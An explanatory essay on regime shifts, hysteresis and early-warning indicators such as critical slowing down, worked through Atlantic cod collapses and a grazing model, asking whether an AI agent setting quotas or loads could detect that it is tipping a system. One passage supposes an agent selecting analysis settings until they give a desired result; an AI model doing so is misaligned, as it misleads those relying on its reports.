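# Detecting when an AI agent's actions push systems toward irreversible regime shifts

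## What is a regime shift, and what makes one irreversible?

A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system behaves, such as a clear lake turning murky, a grassland turning to scrub or a fish stock collapsing. The pressure behind the shift often builds for years with little visible effect, and removing it does not always restore the old state.

The best-known case is northern cod, the stock of Atlantic cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Fleets landed 810,000 tonnes in the peak year, 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Catches fell through the 1970s and rose briefly in the 1980s before the stock collapsed. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* puts the mass of spawning fish at 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 and at 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes in 1992. That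 year Canada imposed a moratorium, which it lifted only in 2024. Small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years, but the large fishery had ended and the stock did not recover for decades.

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions affecting something outside itself. Suppose one had been setting the cod quota, or a price, or the load on a machine. Could it tell that its own decisions were pushing the system toward such a point, early enough to stop? Researchers in resilience ecology, which studies how much disturbance living systems can absorb, have developed methods for detecting an approaching shift, based on a particular model of how systems fail.

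### Balls, valleys and feedbacks

A system's state, such as the amount of fish in the sea, is like the position of a ball on a hilly landscape. A valley floor is a stable state because the ball rolls back after a nudge. If the landscape has two valleys, the system can persist in either of two states under the same outside conditions. Ecologists call these alternative stable states.

The ball can leave its valley in two ways. A shock, such as a storm, a drought or a bad year, can push it over the ridge. Or a slow pressure, called the driver, can make the valley shallower until it disappears and the ball rolls away without a shock. Examples of drivers are nutrients washing into a lake and the rate of harvest. The value of the driver at which the valley disappears is called the threshold, or tipping point.

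Feedbacks create a system's stable states. In a clear shallow lake, rooted plants hold down the sediment, which keeps the water clear enough for light to reach the plants. If enough nutrients enter the lake, algae cloud the water and the plants die from lack of light. The sediment then gets stirred up and keeps the water cloudy. Because the clear and cloudy states each maintain themselves, conditions in between do not last.

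The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling gave ecology much of this vocabulary. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, used the term "domain of attraction" for the set of conditions from which a system returns to its stable state; in the picture it is the whole valley, up to the ridge. Among his evidence were fish in the Great Lakes. Before 1930, fleets worked lake sturgeon, the herring of Lake Erie and the whitefish of Lake Huron hard. High catches lasted a long time and then the populations dropped suddenly, and when fishing eased none of them showed any sign of returning to its old numbers. (Holling granted that sturgeon, which grow slowly and mature late, would have been slow to return anyway.)

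Two decades later, Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, separated two properties that people had conflated under the word "resilience". Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its stable state after a small disturbance, and ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it moves to a different state. In the picture, the steepness of the valley near its floor governs the speed, and the distance to the ridge sets the size. From here on, "resilience" alone means ecological resilience.

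A system can recover quickly from small disturbances but be unable to withstand large ones. Holling's example is the semiarid grasslands of east and south Africa, where wild herds once grazed in short, intense bursts. The bursts favoured deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses, and the quiet periods between them favoured more productive grasses that drought kills easily, so both kinds persisted. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate stocking. Output rose, but the productive grasses crowded out the hardy ones, and a drought that the old mixture would have survived could then let woody shrubs take over. This should worry anyone who would give an agent a steady yield to maintain, because the ranchers' output was rising while the land became more vulnerable to drought.

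### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of regime shifts predates its use in ecology. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the notion of a bifurcation, a qualitative change in behaviour as some condition varies smoothly, to Henri Poincaré's work on rotating fluid masses. Richard Lewontin raised the possibility of multiple stable states in ecology in 1969, Holling developed it in 1973, and Robert May analysed grazing, harvesting and insect-pest models in 1977. Over the same years, the French mathematician René Thom's catastrophe theory, which classifies the ways small smooth changes can produce sudden jumps, became a fad as Christopher Zeeman popularised it and enthusiasts applied it to nearly every science. Critics, notably Zahler and Sussmann, attacked these applications from 1977 on. One major complaint was that early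 uses were merely descriptive, because the theory did not include randomness and so could not be fitted to noisy data. The theory stayed out of favour until the 2000s. By then Marten Scheffer, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues had supported the ecological version with evidence from lakes, reefs and drylands, and Carpenter and William Brock had shown in theory that a lake's fluctuations could grow before it shifted.

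### A pasture with two thresholds

One of the grazing models from that literature is small enough to work by hand. Let V be the mass of plants on a pasture and c the grazing pressure. Then the rate at which V changes is

dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV²/(1 + V²)

The first term is plant growth. Sparse plants multiply freely, and growth stops at V = 10, the most the land can carry. The second term is what the animals eat. *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, which uses the same model, explains that grazing is limited by the supply of plants when they are scarce and by the animals' digestion when they are plentiful. Total consumption therefore levels off near c as plants become more abundant.

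The feedback arises because total grazing levels off as vegetation becomes dense. Each unit of plants loses cV/(1 + V²) to grazing, and this loss shrinks as V rises above 1 because the limited amount that grazers eat is spread over more plants. When dense vegetation loses some plants, each remaining unit loses more to grazing, which thins the vegetation further.

Vegetation holds steady where growth equals loss. Set the two terms equal, divide by V, and rearrange:

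c = V + 1/V − V²/10 − 1/10

This is the grazing pressure that would hold the plants at a given level V. As V increases from near zero, the curve falls, rises and falls again, so over a middle range of c, three values of V satisfy the formula. The highest and lowest are valley floors, and the middle one is the ridge. The thresholds are the curve's turning points, where its slope is zero. This happens when 1 − 1/V² − V/5 = 0, or V³ − 5V² + 5 = 0, which has positive solutions V ≈ 4.78 and V ≈ 1.14. The corresponding values of c are 2.604 and 1.787, approximately.

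| Grazing pressure c | Dense state | Ridge | Overgrazed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | none | none |
| 1.787 | 7.72 | 1.14 | 1.14 (appears here) |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 0.46 |
| 2.604 | 4.78 (vanishes here) | 4.78 | 0.44 |
| 2.7 | none | none | 0.42 |

As a rancher slowly adds animals, raising c from 2.0 to 2.5, plant mass falls by a fifth, from 7.32 to 5.84, which might pass for the effect of a dry year. The pasture still looks green, but it has lost most of its resilience because the distance from the dense state to the ridge has fallen from 5.32 to 2.15. A drought would have to kill 73 per cent of the plants to tip the pasture at c = 2.0, but only 37 per cent at c = 2.5.

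At c ≈ 2.604 the dense state and the ridge meet and vanish. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, the most common mathematical form of a threshold. The vegetation can then settle only in the overgrazed state, so a change in grazing too small to notice makes it drop from 4.78 to 0.44, a loss of about 91 per cent. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) ran the model with small random shocks, raising c evenly from 1 to 2.677 over 1,000 time steps. The vegetation collapsed at about step 970, when c was near 2.63, slightly past the threshold, because a collapse takes time to develop.

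Now the rancher removes animals. The vegetation does not recover at c = 2.5, and at c = 2.0 the pasture has only 0.68 units of plants, compared with 7.32 at the same grazing pressure before the collapse. The overgrazed state disappears and the vegetation grows back only when c drops below 1.787, nearly a third below the collapse threshold of 2.604. This gap between the thresholds for collapse and recovery is called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, the pasture's state depends on its history, so it can't be determined from the current grazing pressure alone.

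### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People use the word for situations that call for quite different responses, and the pasture can illustrate all of them.

Extinction is the strictest form of irreversibility. If V is exactly zero, growth is zero at every value of c, so no grazing policy can bring back plants that have left no seed. Likewise, once the last members of a species die, changing the driver cannot bring the species back.

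Hysteresis is less final because the old state is still possible, but the manager must bring the driver back well past the point where the shift began. Sometimes the manager can instead leave the driver alone and change the system's state directly. At c = 2.0, reseeding the pasture from 0.68 to anything above 2.00 would let it grow the rest of the way by itself. Holling wrote of such cases in 1996 that only deliberate intervention can restore some systems once they have flipped, and that even then success is not assured. The gap between the thresholds for collapse and return can also be wider than in this model. In some systems the threshold for return lies below zero pressure, so removing the driver altogether is not enough.

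Other shifts can be reversed in principle, but recovery takes too long or costs too much. Suppose the rancher cuts grazing to 1.777, just under the threshold for return. Recovery is now certain, but the vegetation stays near its old overgrazed level for a long time, and it takes about 75 units of time to grow from 0.44 to 7. One unit is the time in which sparse, ungrazed plants multiply about 2.7 times. With every animal gone, recovery would take about 4 units. For a community that lives off the pasture, a shift that takes 75 units to reverse may as well be permanent. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe shifts that are "difficult or effectively impossible to reverse on management-relevant timescales", which is a sensible description for a manager but doesn't distinguish hysteresis from slow recovery.

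### Which kind was the cod?

Many ecologists have interpreted the cod's long absence as hysteresis. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* (Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard, 2019) calls the collapse one of the most iconic regime shifts and describes the failure to recover as hysteresis. The pasture model suggests that this explanation may be too simple, because in the model a deep enough cut in grazing reverses the shift, and the cut in fishing was very deep. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing removes fish, has stayed below 0.05 a year since 2004. Mortality from all other causes has averaged 0.47 a year since 1995, roughly ten times as much. Either the stock can recover only when there is almost no fishing, or something besides fishing was holding it down.

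Several things may have held back the cod's recovery. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have not returned to their former numbers. *Forecasting the Major Influences of Predation and Environment on Cod Recovery* lists mechanisms that can keep a depleted stock small, including depensation, in which a population reproduces less per head once it is small, and "predator pits", in which predators keep a population from growing past a certain size. These are true feedbacks and could create a second stable state. If the ocean stays cold or food stays scarce for decades, however, the outside conditions have changed, and there may only ever have been one stable state, which moved.

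Temperature raises the same ambiguity for cod elsewhere. Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, examined 19 collapsed cod stocks and counted two as fully recovered, six as recovering and eleven as still depleted. They fitted each stock with a catastrophe theory model that includes randomness and in which sea temperature determines whether the stock responds to fishing smoothly or in jumps. Sixteen of the 19 fits passed their checks, and temperature was a significant predictor in 13 of those. They conclude that warming can turn a smooth response into one with hysteresis. For northern cod itself, temperature was not significant. Fishing was significant, but the fit linked heavier fishing to a larger stock, probably because the record shows decades of plentiful fish and heavy fishing followed by decades of few fish and hardly any fishing.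 This fit describes the history well but is weak evidence about its cause, and Sguotti and colleagues say that their model cannot reveal the underlying ecological processes.

In western Baltic cod, the apparent strength of hysteresis depends on what one counts as the driver. Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues (2021), in *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, found that the spawning stock did not grow even when fishing mortality was at a record low from 2016 to 2018, which looks like strong hysteresis. But when they divided fishing mortality by the number of young fish joining the stock each year, they found that fishing was at a record high relative to what the stock could replace. They argue that overfishing pushed the stock past a tipping point in the early 2000s and that warming now holds it in a low state that is likely irreversible. Neither a fishery manager nor an agent that controlled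 only the quota could lower the temperature of the Baltic, so whether a shift can be undone depends partly on who controls which drivers.

The size of a population decline does not reliably predict whether it will be permanent. Norwegian spring-spawning herring fell from more than 14 million tonnes in 1956 to less than 0.1 million in 1972, a far steeper drop than the northern cod's, yet the stock is now among the largest herring stocks in the world, according to *Stock collapse and its effect on species interactions*. The neighbouring cod stock in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence has been in Canada's "critical zone" since 1990. In 2025 it was at 30 per cent of the level needed to leave that zone, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod Stock (3Pn, 4RS) in 2025* (2026).

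Even the northern cod have begun to recover. The 2026 assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 284,000 in 2022, with a 70 per cent probability that it is in the "Healthy Zone". Some of the improvement in status comes from a change in the threshold. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery* notes that in 2023 the department lowered the limit for a critical stock from about 790,000 tonnes to 260,000, and that the present stock would still be critical under the old limit. The department concedes that the stock's perceived status has improved more than the change in biomass supports. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) denies that the amount of cod has meaningfully increased at all. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate that nearly doubled in four years, although the department had to leave out recent tagging data to stabilise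 its model. ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* (2026) reports that Canada has raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The department projects that with slightly larger removals, of 64,000 tonnes, the stock would have a 44 per cent chance of shrinking by 2029.

Northern cod is the standard example of an irreversible collapse, but the population now appears to be recovering, very slowly and only partially, and it is still unknown whether it ever had two stable states. Many other supposed regime shifts are also in doubt, because nobody has shown that they involve a threshold.

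### What a warning could tell an agent

Early warning methods look for signs that the valley around the present state is flattening, chiefly slower recovery from small disturbances. They are therefore methods for detecting the approach to a fold, the threshold at which hysteresis begins. They do not estimate where the threshold for return lies or how long a return would take. They also do not establish that there is any hysteresis, since Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite work showing that the same signals can precede gradual, easily reversed transitions. Clements and colleagues add that the signals should also appear when a collapsed system is about to recover, because the overgrazed valley also flattens before it vanishes. To judge which kind of change it was facing, an agent would also need to know about feedbacks, costs and what can go extinct.

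The methods also depend on an inference. They measure how quickly a system recovers, and the agent must infer from this how large a shock the system can still take, which Holling distinguished from recovery speed. In the pasture model, both decline as c approaches 2.604, so recovery speed can be used as a proxy. On the African rangelands, the important loss was of drought-resistant grasses, and the speed at which the remaining grass grew back after ordinary grazing might have given no sign of that loss until the drought came.

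## What signs does a system give as it nears a threshold?

The main sign is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, until at the threshold it stops recovering. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace it to physicists' work on magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. The effect can be derived with a little calculus, and the warning methods can fail if any assumption in the derivation doesn't hold.

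### Why recovery slows

Write the pasture model as dV/dt = f(V), where f is plant growth minus grazing. At a stable state V\* the two balance, so f(V\*) = 0. Now suppose a dry week leaves the plants a small amount y away from V\*. Over such a short distance the curve of f is nearly a straight line, so

dy/dt ≈ λy, where λ is the slope of f at V\*

After this step, called linearisation, the deviation is y(t) = y(0)e^(λt). At a stable state λ is negative, so the deviation dies away. The recovery rate is |λ|, and 1/|λ| is the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its starting size.

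The graph of f against V shows why λ reaches zero at a fold. The curve crosses zero on its way down at the dense state, so plants above that level die back and plants below it regrow. It crosses zero on its way up at the ridge, and it forms a hump between the two crossings. More grazing lowers the hump and brings the crossings together. At the fold they merge, and the curve just touches zero at the top of the hump, where its slope is zero.

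For the pasture, λ = 1 − V/5 − 2cV/(1 + V²)². At c = 2.6, the dense state is exactly V = 5 and λ = −1/26, so a deviation takes 26 units of time to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size, compared with 1.3 units at c = 1.0.

Close to its threshold, every fold reduces in suitable units to dx/dt = μ − x², where μ is the distance between the driver and its threshold. The stable state is at √μ, the ridge is at −√μ, and the slope at the stable state is −2√μ. The recovery rate is therefore 2√μ, which is also the distance from the stable state to the ridge.

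Recovery speed is used as a proxy for resilience because both fall as a system approaches a fold. In the pasture, the recovery rate is about 0.09 times the distance to the ridge at c = 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reports that in more realistic models the rate and the distance still fall together, often nearly in proportion. But the argument applies only to a single variable approaching a fold, so it doesn't show that the proxy works in cases like the African rangelands.

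### From slow recovery to larger fluctuations

Few managers can push an ecosystem and time its return, but the weather pushes it constantly. Add random shocks to the linear equation:

dy = λy dt + s dW

Here dW is white noise, meaning shocks that are independent of one another, and s is their strength. If someone observes the system at intervals of Δt, the old deviation shrinks by a factor of e^(λΔt) between observations and new shocks add to what remains. The new shocks have nothing to do with the old deviation, so the correlation between one observation and the next, called lag-1 autocorrelation or AC1, is simply the shrinking factor:

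AC1 = e^(λΔt)

The variance follows from a balance. Shocks add s² to it per unit of time, while recovery removes 2|λ| times whatever variance there is, because a squared deviation decays twice as fast as the deviation itself. The two are equal when

variance = s²/(2|λ|)

As λ approaches zero, AC1 approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. For the pasture, observed once per unit of time, the formulas give:

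| Grazing pressure c | λ | Recovery time 1/\|λ\| | AC1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.78 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.64 s² |
| 2.0 | −0.47 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 1.06 s² |
| 2.5 | −0.19 | 5.2 | 0.83 | 2.6 s² |
| 2.6 | −0.038 | 26 | 0.96 | 13 s² |

Most of the rise in variance comes just before the threshold at c = 2.604. Variance grows by about 2 s² between c = 1.0 and c = 2.5, more than nine tenths of the way to the threshold, and by more than 10 s² over the next 0.1. AC1 rises more evenly, so it is more useful than variance while there is still time to act.

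The formulas give an infinite variance at the threshold only because they use a straight-line approximation. At c = 2.6 the ridge is only 0.44 below the dense state, and with s = 0.12 an ordinary swing of one standard deviation would reach it. A noisy pasture will usually collapse before it reaches the threshold.

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list the conditions this reasoning needs, which they say researchers do not always state. The driver must move slowly and steadily toward a bifurcation, the noise must be simple and weak, and the observations must be frequent and accurate enough to estimate λ. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets these conditions.

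### The standard procedure

Dakos and colleagues set out the usual method and tried it on the 970 time steps before their simulated pasture collapsed.

1. Take evenly spaced observations from before any visible shift, fit a smooth curve through them and subtract it, keeping the residuals.
2. Place a window over the first half of the record and slide it forward one observation at a time.
3. Compute AC1 and the variance (or its square root, the standard deviation) inside each window.
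4. Measure the trend in each indicator with Kendall's τ. Compare every pair of windows, and subtract the share of pairs in which the indicator fell from the share in which it rose. A τ of 1 means it always rose, and −1 that it always fell.
5. Fit a simple statistical model with no approaching threshold to the residuals, generate 1,000 artificial records from it, and count how many show a trend as strong as the real one. These artificial records are called surrogates.

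Lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) rose with a Kendall's τ of 0.944, which at most one surrogate in a thousand matched. The standard deviation also rose, but about 7 per cent of surrogates did as well, so its rise was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This may be partly because the shocks in this simulation were proportional to plant mass, so they weakened as grazing thinned the plants. With such shocks, the variance formula gives a rise of only 12 per cent between c = 1.0 and c = 2.0, compared with 65 per cent for constant shocks. Conditions were also close to ideal, with hundreds of evenly spaced observations and a fold that was known to exist.

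Every step involves a choice that can change the answer, beginning with how often to observe. If the rancher measured the pasture every 10 units of time instead of every unit, AC1 would be 0.01 at c = 2.0, only 0.15 at c = 2.5, and then 0.68 at c = 2.6. The plants would have had time to recover between visits, so the signal would appear only near the end. Dakos and colleagues point out that many sampling schemes deliberately space observations out to avoid the autocorrelation that this method needs.

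Smoothing has to remove the slow decline in the plants, since a trend by itself raises both variance and autocorrelation. But a smoothing curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that can signal a nearing threshold. When Dakos and colleagues used very narrow smoothing, the trend in standard deviation turned negative in some cases.

A longer window makes the AC1 estimate more precise but slower to reflect change. With 50 observations, the standard error on an AC1 of 0.62 is about 0.11, so the rise to 0.83 at c = 2.5 is only about twice the error. With 485 observations, the error falls to about 0.04, but the last window in the simulation then covers every grazing pressure from 1.8 to 2.6, so its AC1 combines data from a fairly safe pasture and a collapsing one. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window.

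Neighbouring windows also share nearly all their data, so the indicator drifts smoothly even when nothing is happening. The surrogates are necessary because a high τ can easily arise by chance. One common way to make them is to shuffle the timing of a record's rhythms while preserving their strength. Du Plessis and colleagues cite work arguing that this can be the wrong comparison when the record has gaps, and that surrogates from a simple autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the previous two, may do better.

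The analyst must also decide which direction of change counts as a warning. In some systems the valley narrows instead of flattening, and both indicators fall as the transition approaches. When nobody knows the mechanism in advance, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend testing for a change in either direction.

The usual safeguard is to repeat the analysis with many settings. Dakos and colleagues tried windows from 25 to 75 per cent of the record and a wide range of smoothing, and the rise in AC1 was significant in every combination. But software can run hundreds of combinations in seconds, so it is easy to pick one that gives the desired result. To prevent this, an agent would have to fix its settings before looking at the data, or report the results for every setting it tried.

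### Other signs

The most direct measurement is to disturb the system deliberately and time its recovery. The disturbance can be very small, since only the behaviour near the stable state matters, and Scheffer and colleagues argue that the test need not risk causing a collapse. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues did this with a laser in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (2024). A laser's threshold is the pump power at which it starts to emit light, and recovery slows there for the same reason as at a fold, although this threshold is not a fold. At each power setting, they briefly changed the losses inside the laser 100 times and timed the pulse of light that followed each change.

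The pulses varied greatly from kick to kick near the threshold, but their average length peaked there, as the theory predicts. Kicks of one microsecond produced no response well below the threshold, so they gave no advance warning. Kicks of 2.5 microseconds did, but they lasted long enough to shift the threshold, and the peak came at 98 per cent of the true value. When the experimenters raised the pump power steadily, the slowest recovery came after the laser had passed its threshold, and the delay grew with the speed of the ramp. An earlier attempt had failed completely because it disturbed the pump power, which has no effect on the light below the threshold. Probing a system this way requires briefly and repeatedly disturbing the part that is slowing down, while the driver is barely changing.

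Skewness measures how lopsided the fluctuations are. The valley slopes more gently on the side facing the ridge, so the system spends more time there and the distribution of its states grows a tail in that direction. In the simulated pasture, skewness fell, as expected with the ridge below the dense state, but most surrogates showed trends just as strong.

Flickering occurs when shocks are strong enough to throw the system into the other valley and back. Dakos and colleagues also simulated this, using larger shocks over 10,000 steps. Visits to the overgrazed state became more frequent after about step 2,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, because the pasture was by then overgrazed most of the time. Someone who saw only the last fifth of that record would have concluded that the pasture was calming down. Unlike slowing down, flickering gives a glimpse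 of the alternative state. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes how to estimate the shape of both valleys from how often the system occupies each state.

Spatial indicators use a snapshot of many places instead of a long record. Near a threshold, neighbouring patches tend to become more alike, while differences across the landscape tend to grow. *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions* is a guide to measuring these patterns. Spatial indicators work less well when the units being compared already differ from one another. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) simulated ecological, epidemic and other models on 40 networks. When they pushed a system toward collapse by weakening the links between units, the ordinary spatial variance fell, because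 the links had been causing most of the differences between units.

They corrected for this by subtracting from each unit its own average state far from the threshold, then taking the variance of what was left. In eight of their ten set-ups, this corrected variance steepened detectably before the threshold in at least 85 per cent of networks. It also kept most of its performance when they observed only a fifth of the units.

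A system with many variables slows down mainly in one combination of them, so an observer who measures the wrong thing will see little change. Multivariate methods address this separate problem. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) worked out what happens when a measurement mixes the slowing variable with an unrelated, steady one. If the rancher's measurement includes unrelated fluctuations with a variance of 5 s², the total variance rises by only a quarter between c = 2.0 and c = 2.5, from 6.06 to 7.6 s², even though the plants' own variance more than doubles.

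Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, propose using the data to choose which combination of observables to monitor, by searching for the pattern of deviation that takes longest to fade. The method worked in a global ocean model, but their data sets typically held about 10,000 samples, which a lake manager taking monthly readings would need more than 800 years to collect.

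### Direction and distance

Suppose an agent managing the pasture runs the whole procedure and finds a τ of 0.94 for AC1. It has good evidence that the valley has flattened over the recorded period, but it still does not know how many more animals the pasture can carry.

Kendall's τ measures only how consistently an indicator rose. An AC1 that rose from 0.50 to 0.51 without ever falling would score a perfect 1. The size of the variance depends on the unknown strength of the shocks, so a variance of 2.6 could mean that c = 2.5 and s = 1, or that c = 1.0 and the shocks are twice as strong. AC1 is more informative because s cancels out, leaving the recovery rate, λ = ln(AC1)/Δt. Even so, a recovery time of five years might be alarming in a meadow and normal in a forest. The indicators may also change for reasons unrelated to a threshold. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues call slowing down a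 "broad spectrum" indicator, since cold weather, for instance, can slow a system nowhere near a threshold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) adds that variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a system with no threshold if the shocks are correlated and their character changes over time.

With a good enough model, an analyst could calculate how far a system is from its threshold. Anyone who knew the pasture equation could fit it to the data and find the threshold at 2.604, but nobody has an equation that good for most real systems. In *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, Lade and Gross (2012) propose an intermediate approach: the analyst specifies which processes affect which quantities without committing to exact formulas. They argue that, under suitable conditions, this partial knowledge reduces the amount of data needed for a reliable warning.

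Knowing that the threshold is a fold can be enough to estimate where it lies. Near a fold, the recovery rate λ is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold, so λ² falls to zero along a straight line. In the pasture, λ² is 0.224 at c = 2.0 and 0.037 at c = 2.5, and a line through those points reaches zero at c = 2.60, which is almost exactly right. A line through λ instead of λ² would put the threshold at 2.84, and a rancher who relied on that estimate would destroy the pasture. Extrapolating λ would be correct for a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillations, so the analyst has to know which kind of threshold lies ahead.

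This calculation also requires the value of the driver, which ecologists often don't know. Dakos and colleagues regard it as the most valuable extra information. An agent that sets the driver, here the grazing pressure, would know its value.

However, this estimate is sensitive to sampling error. With 50 observations at c = 2.5, the standard error on AC1 is about 0.08. Errors of up to that size in either direction would put the estimated threshold anywhere from 2.52 to 2.82, even if the AC1 value at c = 2.0 is exact. The estimated margin could then be as low as 0.02 or as high as 0.32, while the true margin is 0.10. This uncertainty does not necessarily shrink as the system nears the threshold. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) found in simulations that the uncertainty of its indicators became large close to the transition.

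Du Plessis and colleagues describe other ways the extrapolation can fail. The driver may change speed or reverse. A different part of the system may become the slowest, which bends the line, or the system may still be too far from the fold for the straight-line rule to hold. They recommend forecasting only whether a shift will happen within a stated period, since a prediction with no time limit can never be proved wrong.

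The other way to estimate the distance to the threshold is to compare today's variance with an earlier one. Near a fold, 1/variance² is proportional to the distance, so if the shocks have not changed, the comparison shows what fraction of the distance is left without knowing s. With c = 2.0 as the reference, the variance at c = 2.5 correctly implies that 17 per cent of the distance remains. But if the measurement includes the unrelated fluctuations from the earlier example, the same calculation gives 64 per cent. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this error always makes the threshold look farther away than it is.

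A reference level also has to be measured when the system is healthy, or at least at a known point in its decline. An agent that took over the pasture at c = 2.5 would have no such record, so a steady AC1 of 0.83 would look normal to it.

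## Which shifts come without those signs?

The signs described so far all come from a valley that flattens. A system can also leave a valley that has kept its shape, and then those signs may never appear. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2012), in *Tipping points in open systems*, sorted abrupt shifts by cause:

- In bifurcation-induced tipping, the driver slowly crosses a threshold and the valley disappears, as in the pasture.
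- In noise-induced tipping, random shocks carry the system over the ridge while the valley is still there.
- In rate-induced tipping, the driver moves the valley faster than the system can follow.

Only bifurcation-induced tipping requires λ, the slope that sets the recovery rate, to reach zero. When noise or a fast driver causes the shift, λ at the valley floor can stay constant until it happens, so Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect methods based on slowing down to work. Real shifts often combine causes, as when drought kills a pasture already weakened by overgrazing. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists two more kinds of tipping. A single large shock can tip a system, and a system with a regular cycle may tip mainly in one phase, so a harvest it survives in summer might destroy it in winter.

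### A valley that moves too fast

Rate-induced tipping has a model simple enough to solve by hand:

dx/dt = (x + rt)² − m

The driver is rt, which rises at a constant speed r, and m is a fixed positive number. With the driver frozen at any moment, the system has a stable state at x = −rt − √m and a ridge at x = −rt + √m. As the driver rises, the valley around the stable state moves but keeps its shape, so the distance from the stable state to the ridge is always 2√m and the slope at the stable state is always −2√m.

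To find out whether the system keeps up, measure its position relative to the valley by setting y = x + rt. Then y changes at the rate dx/dt + r, so

dy/dt = y² − m + r

If r is less than m, there is a stable state at y = −√(m − r), and the system follows the valley at a constant distance behind its floor. If r is greater than m, there is no stable state, and the system falls behind, crosses the ridge and runs away. The critical rate is therefore m, even though the valley, if stopped at any moment, would be as stable as it was at the start.

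With m = 1, the valley floor is at y = −1 and the ridge is at y = 1. The system trails the floor by 0.29 when r = 0.5, by 0.68 when r = 0.9, and by 1 when r = 1. At r = 1 it is halfway to the ridge, where the pull back toward the floor is strongest, so it cannot keep up with a valley that moves any faster. At r = 1.1, a system that starts on the floor takes about 8 units of time to reach the ridge. If the driver stops before then, the system returns to the floor.

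A driver that moves only a limited distance can therefore go faster without causing tipping. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, studied this model with a driver that speeds up, then slows to a stop after moving 3 units. Their critical value works out to a peak speed of 3, three times the limit for a driver that never stops.

Wieczorek (2013), in *Rate‑Induced Tipping Points*, notes that some systems have critical rates of change in a driver but no critical levels. The "compost bomb" model of peat soil, for example, has a single stable state at every fixed temperature but releases a burst of carbon if the soil warms too quickly. The damage can be permanent. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two interacting populations keep up with a driver that rises at a rate of 0.01, but both die out at 0.03. The threshold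 is this sharp only for systems that start from a steady state. For systems that fluctuate chaotically, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* describes a probability of tipping at each rate.

This is a particular danger with AI agents because they can act much faster than the managers for whom ecologists designed these methods. A fishery manager who changes a quota once a year gives the fish some time to respond, whereas an agent could adjust a price or a machine's load thousands of times a day. In the moving-valley model, an agent could confirm before each step that the system would be stable at the new setting and still tip it by moving too fast. Systems that recover slowly are especially vulnerable. The critical rate in this model is a quarter of the square of the recovery rate, so halving the recovery rate reduces the critical rate to a quarter of its previous value.

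Speed can also help, because a system can survive briefly crossing an ordinary threshold if the driver returns before the collapse takes hold. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) cites an inverse-square law for such overshoots. If the driver stays past the threshold twice as long, it can go only a quarter as far beyond it without causing collapse.

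### Warnings under a fast driver

Rate-induced tipping can sometimes show the usual signs. In the model above, small deviations from the trailing position decay at a rate of 2√(m − r), which falls to zero as r approaches m. An agent that raised its speed very gradually, and stayed at each speed long enough to measure the recovery rate, could detect the limit before reaching it. Ashwin and colleagues acknowledge that such steady cases may be predictable.

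Shifts caused by short bursts of change are harder to detect in advance. Ritchie and Sieber added noise to their model and set the driver's peak speed just below the critical rate. Autocorrelation had only begun to rise when the driver was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. Both indicators rose before the moment when escape was most likely, but that moment came only about three recovery times after the driver's peak speed. Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators from the full probability distribution of outcomes. An observer with a single record would have to estimate them from a window of data, and a useful window would probably be longer than the warning.

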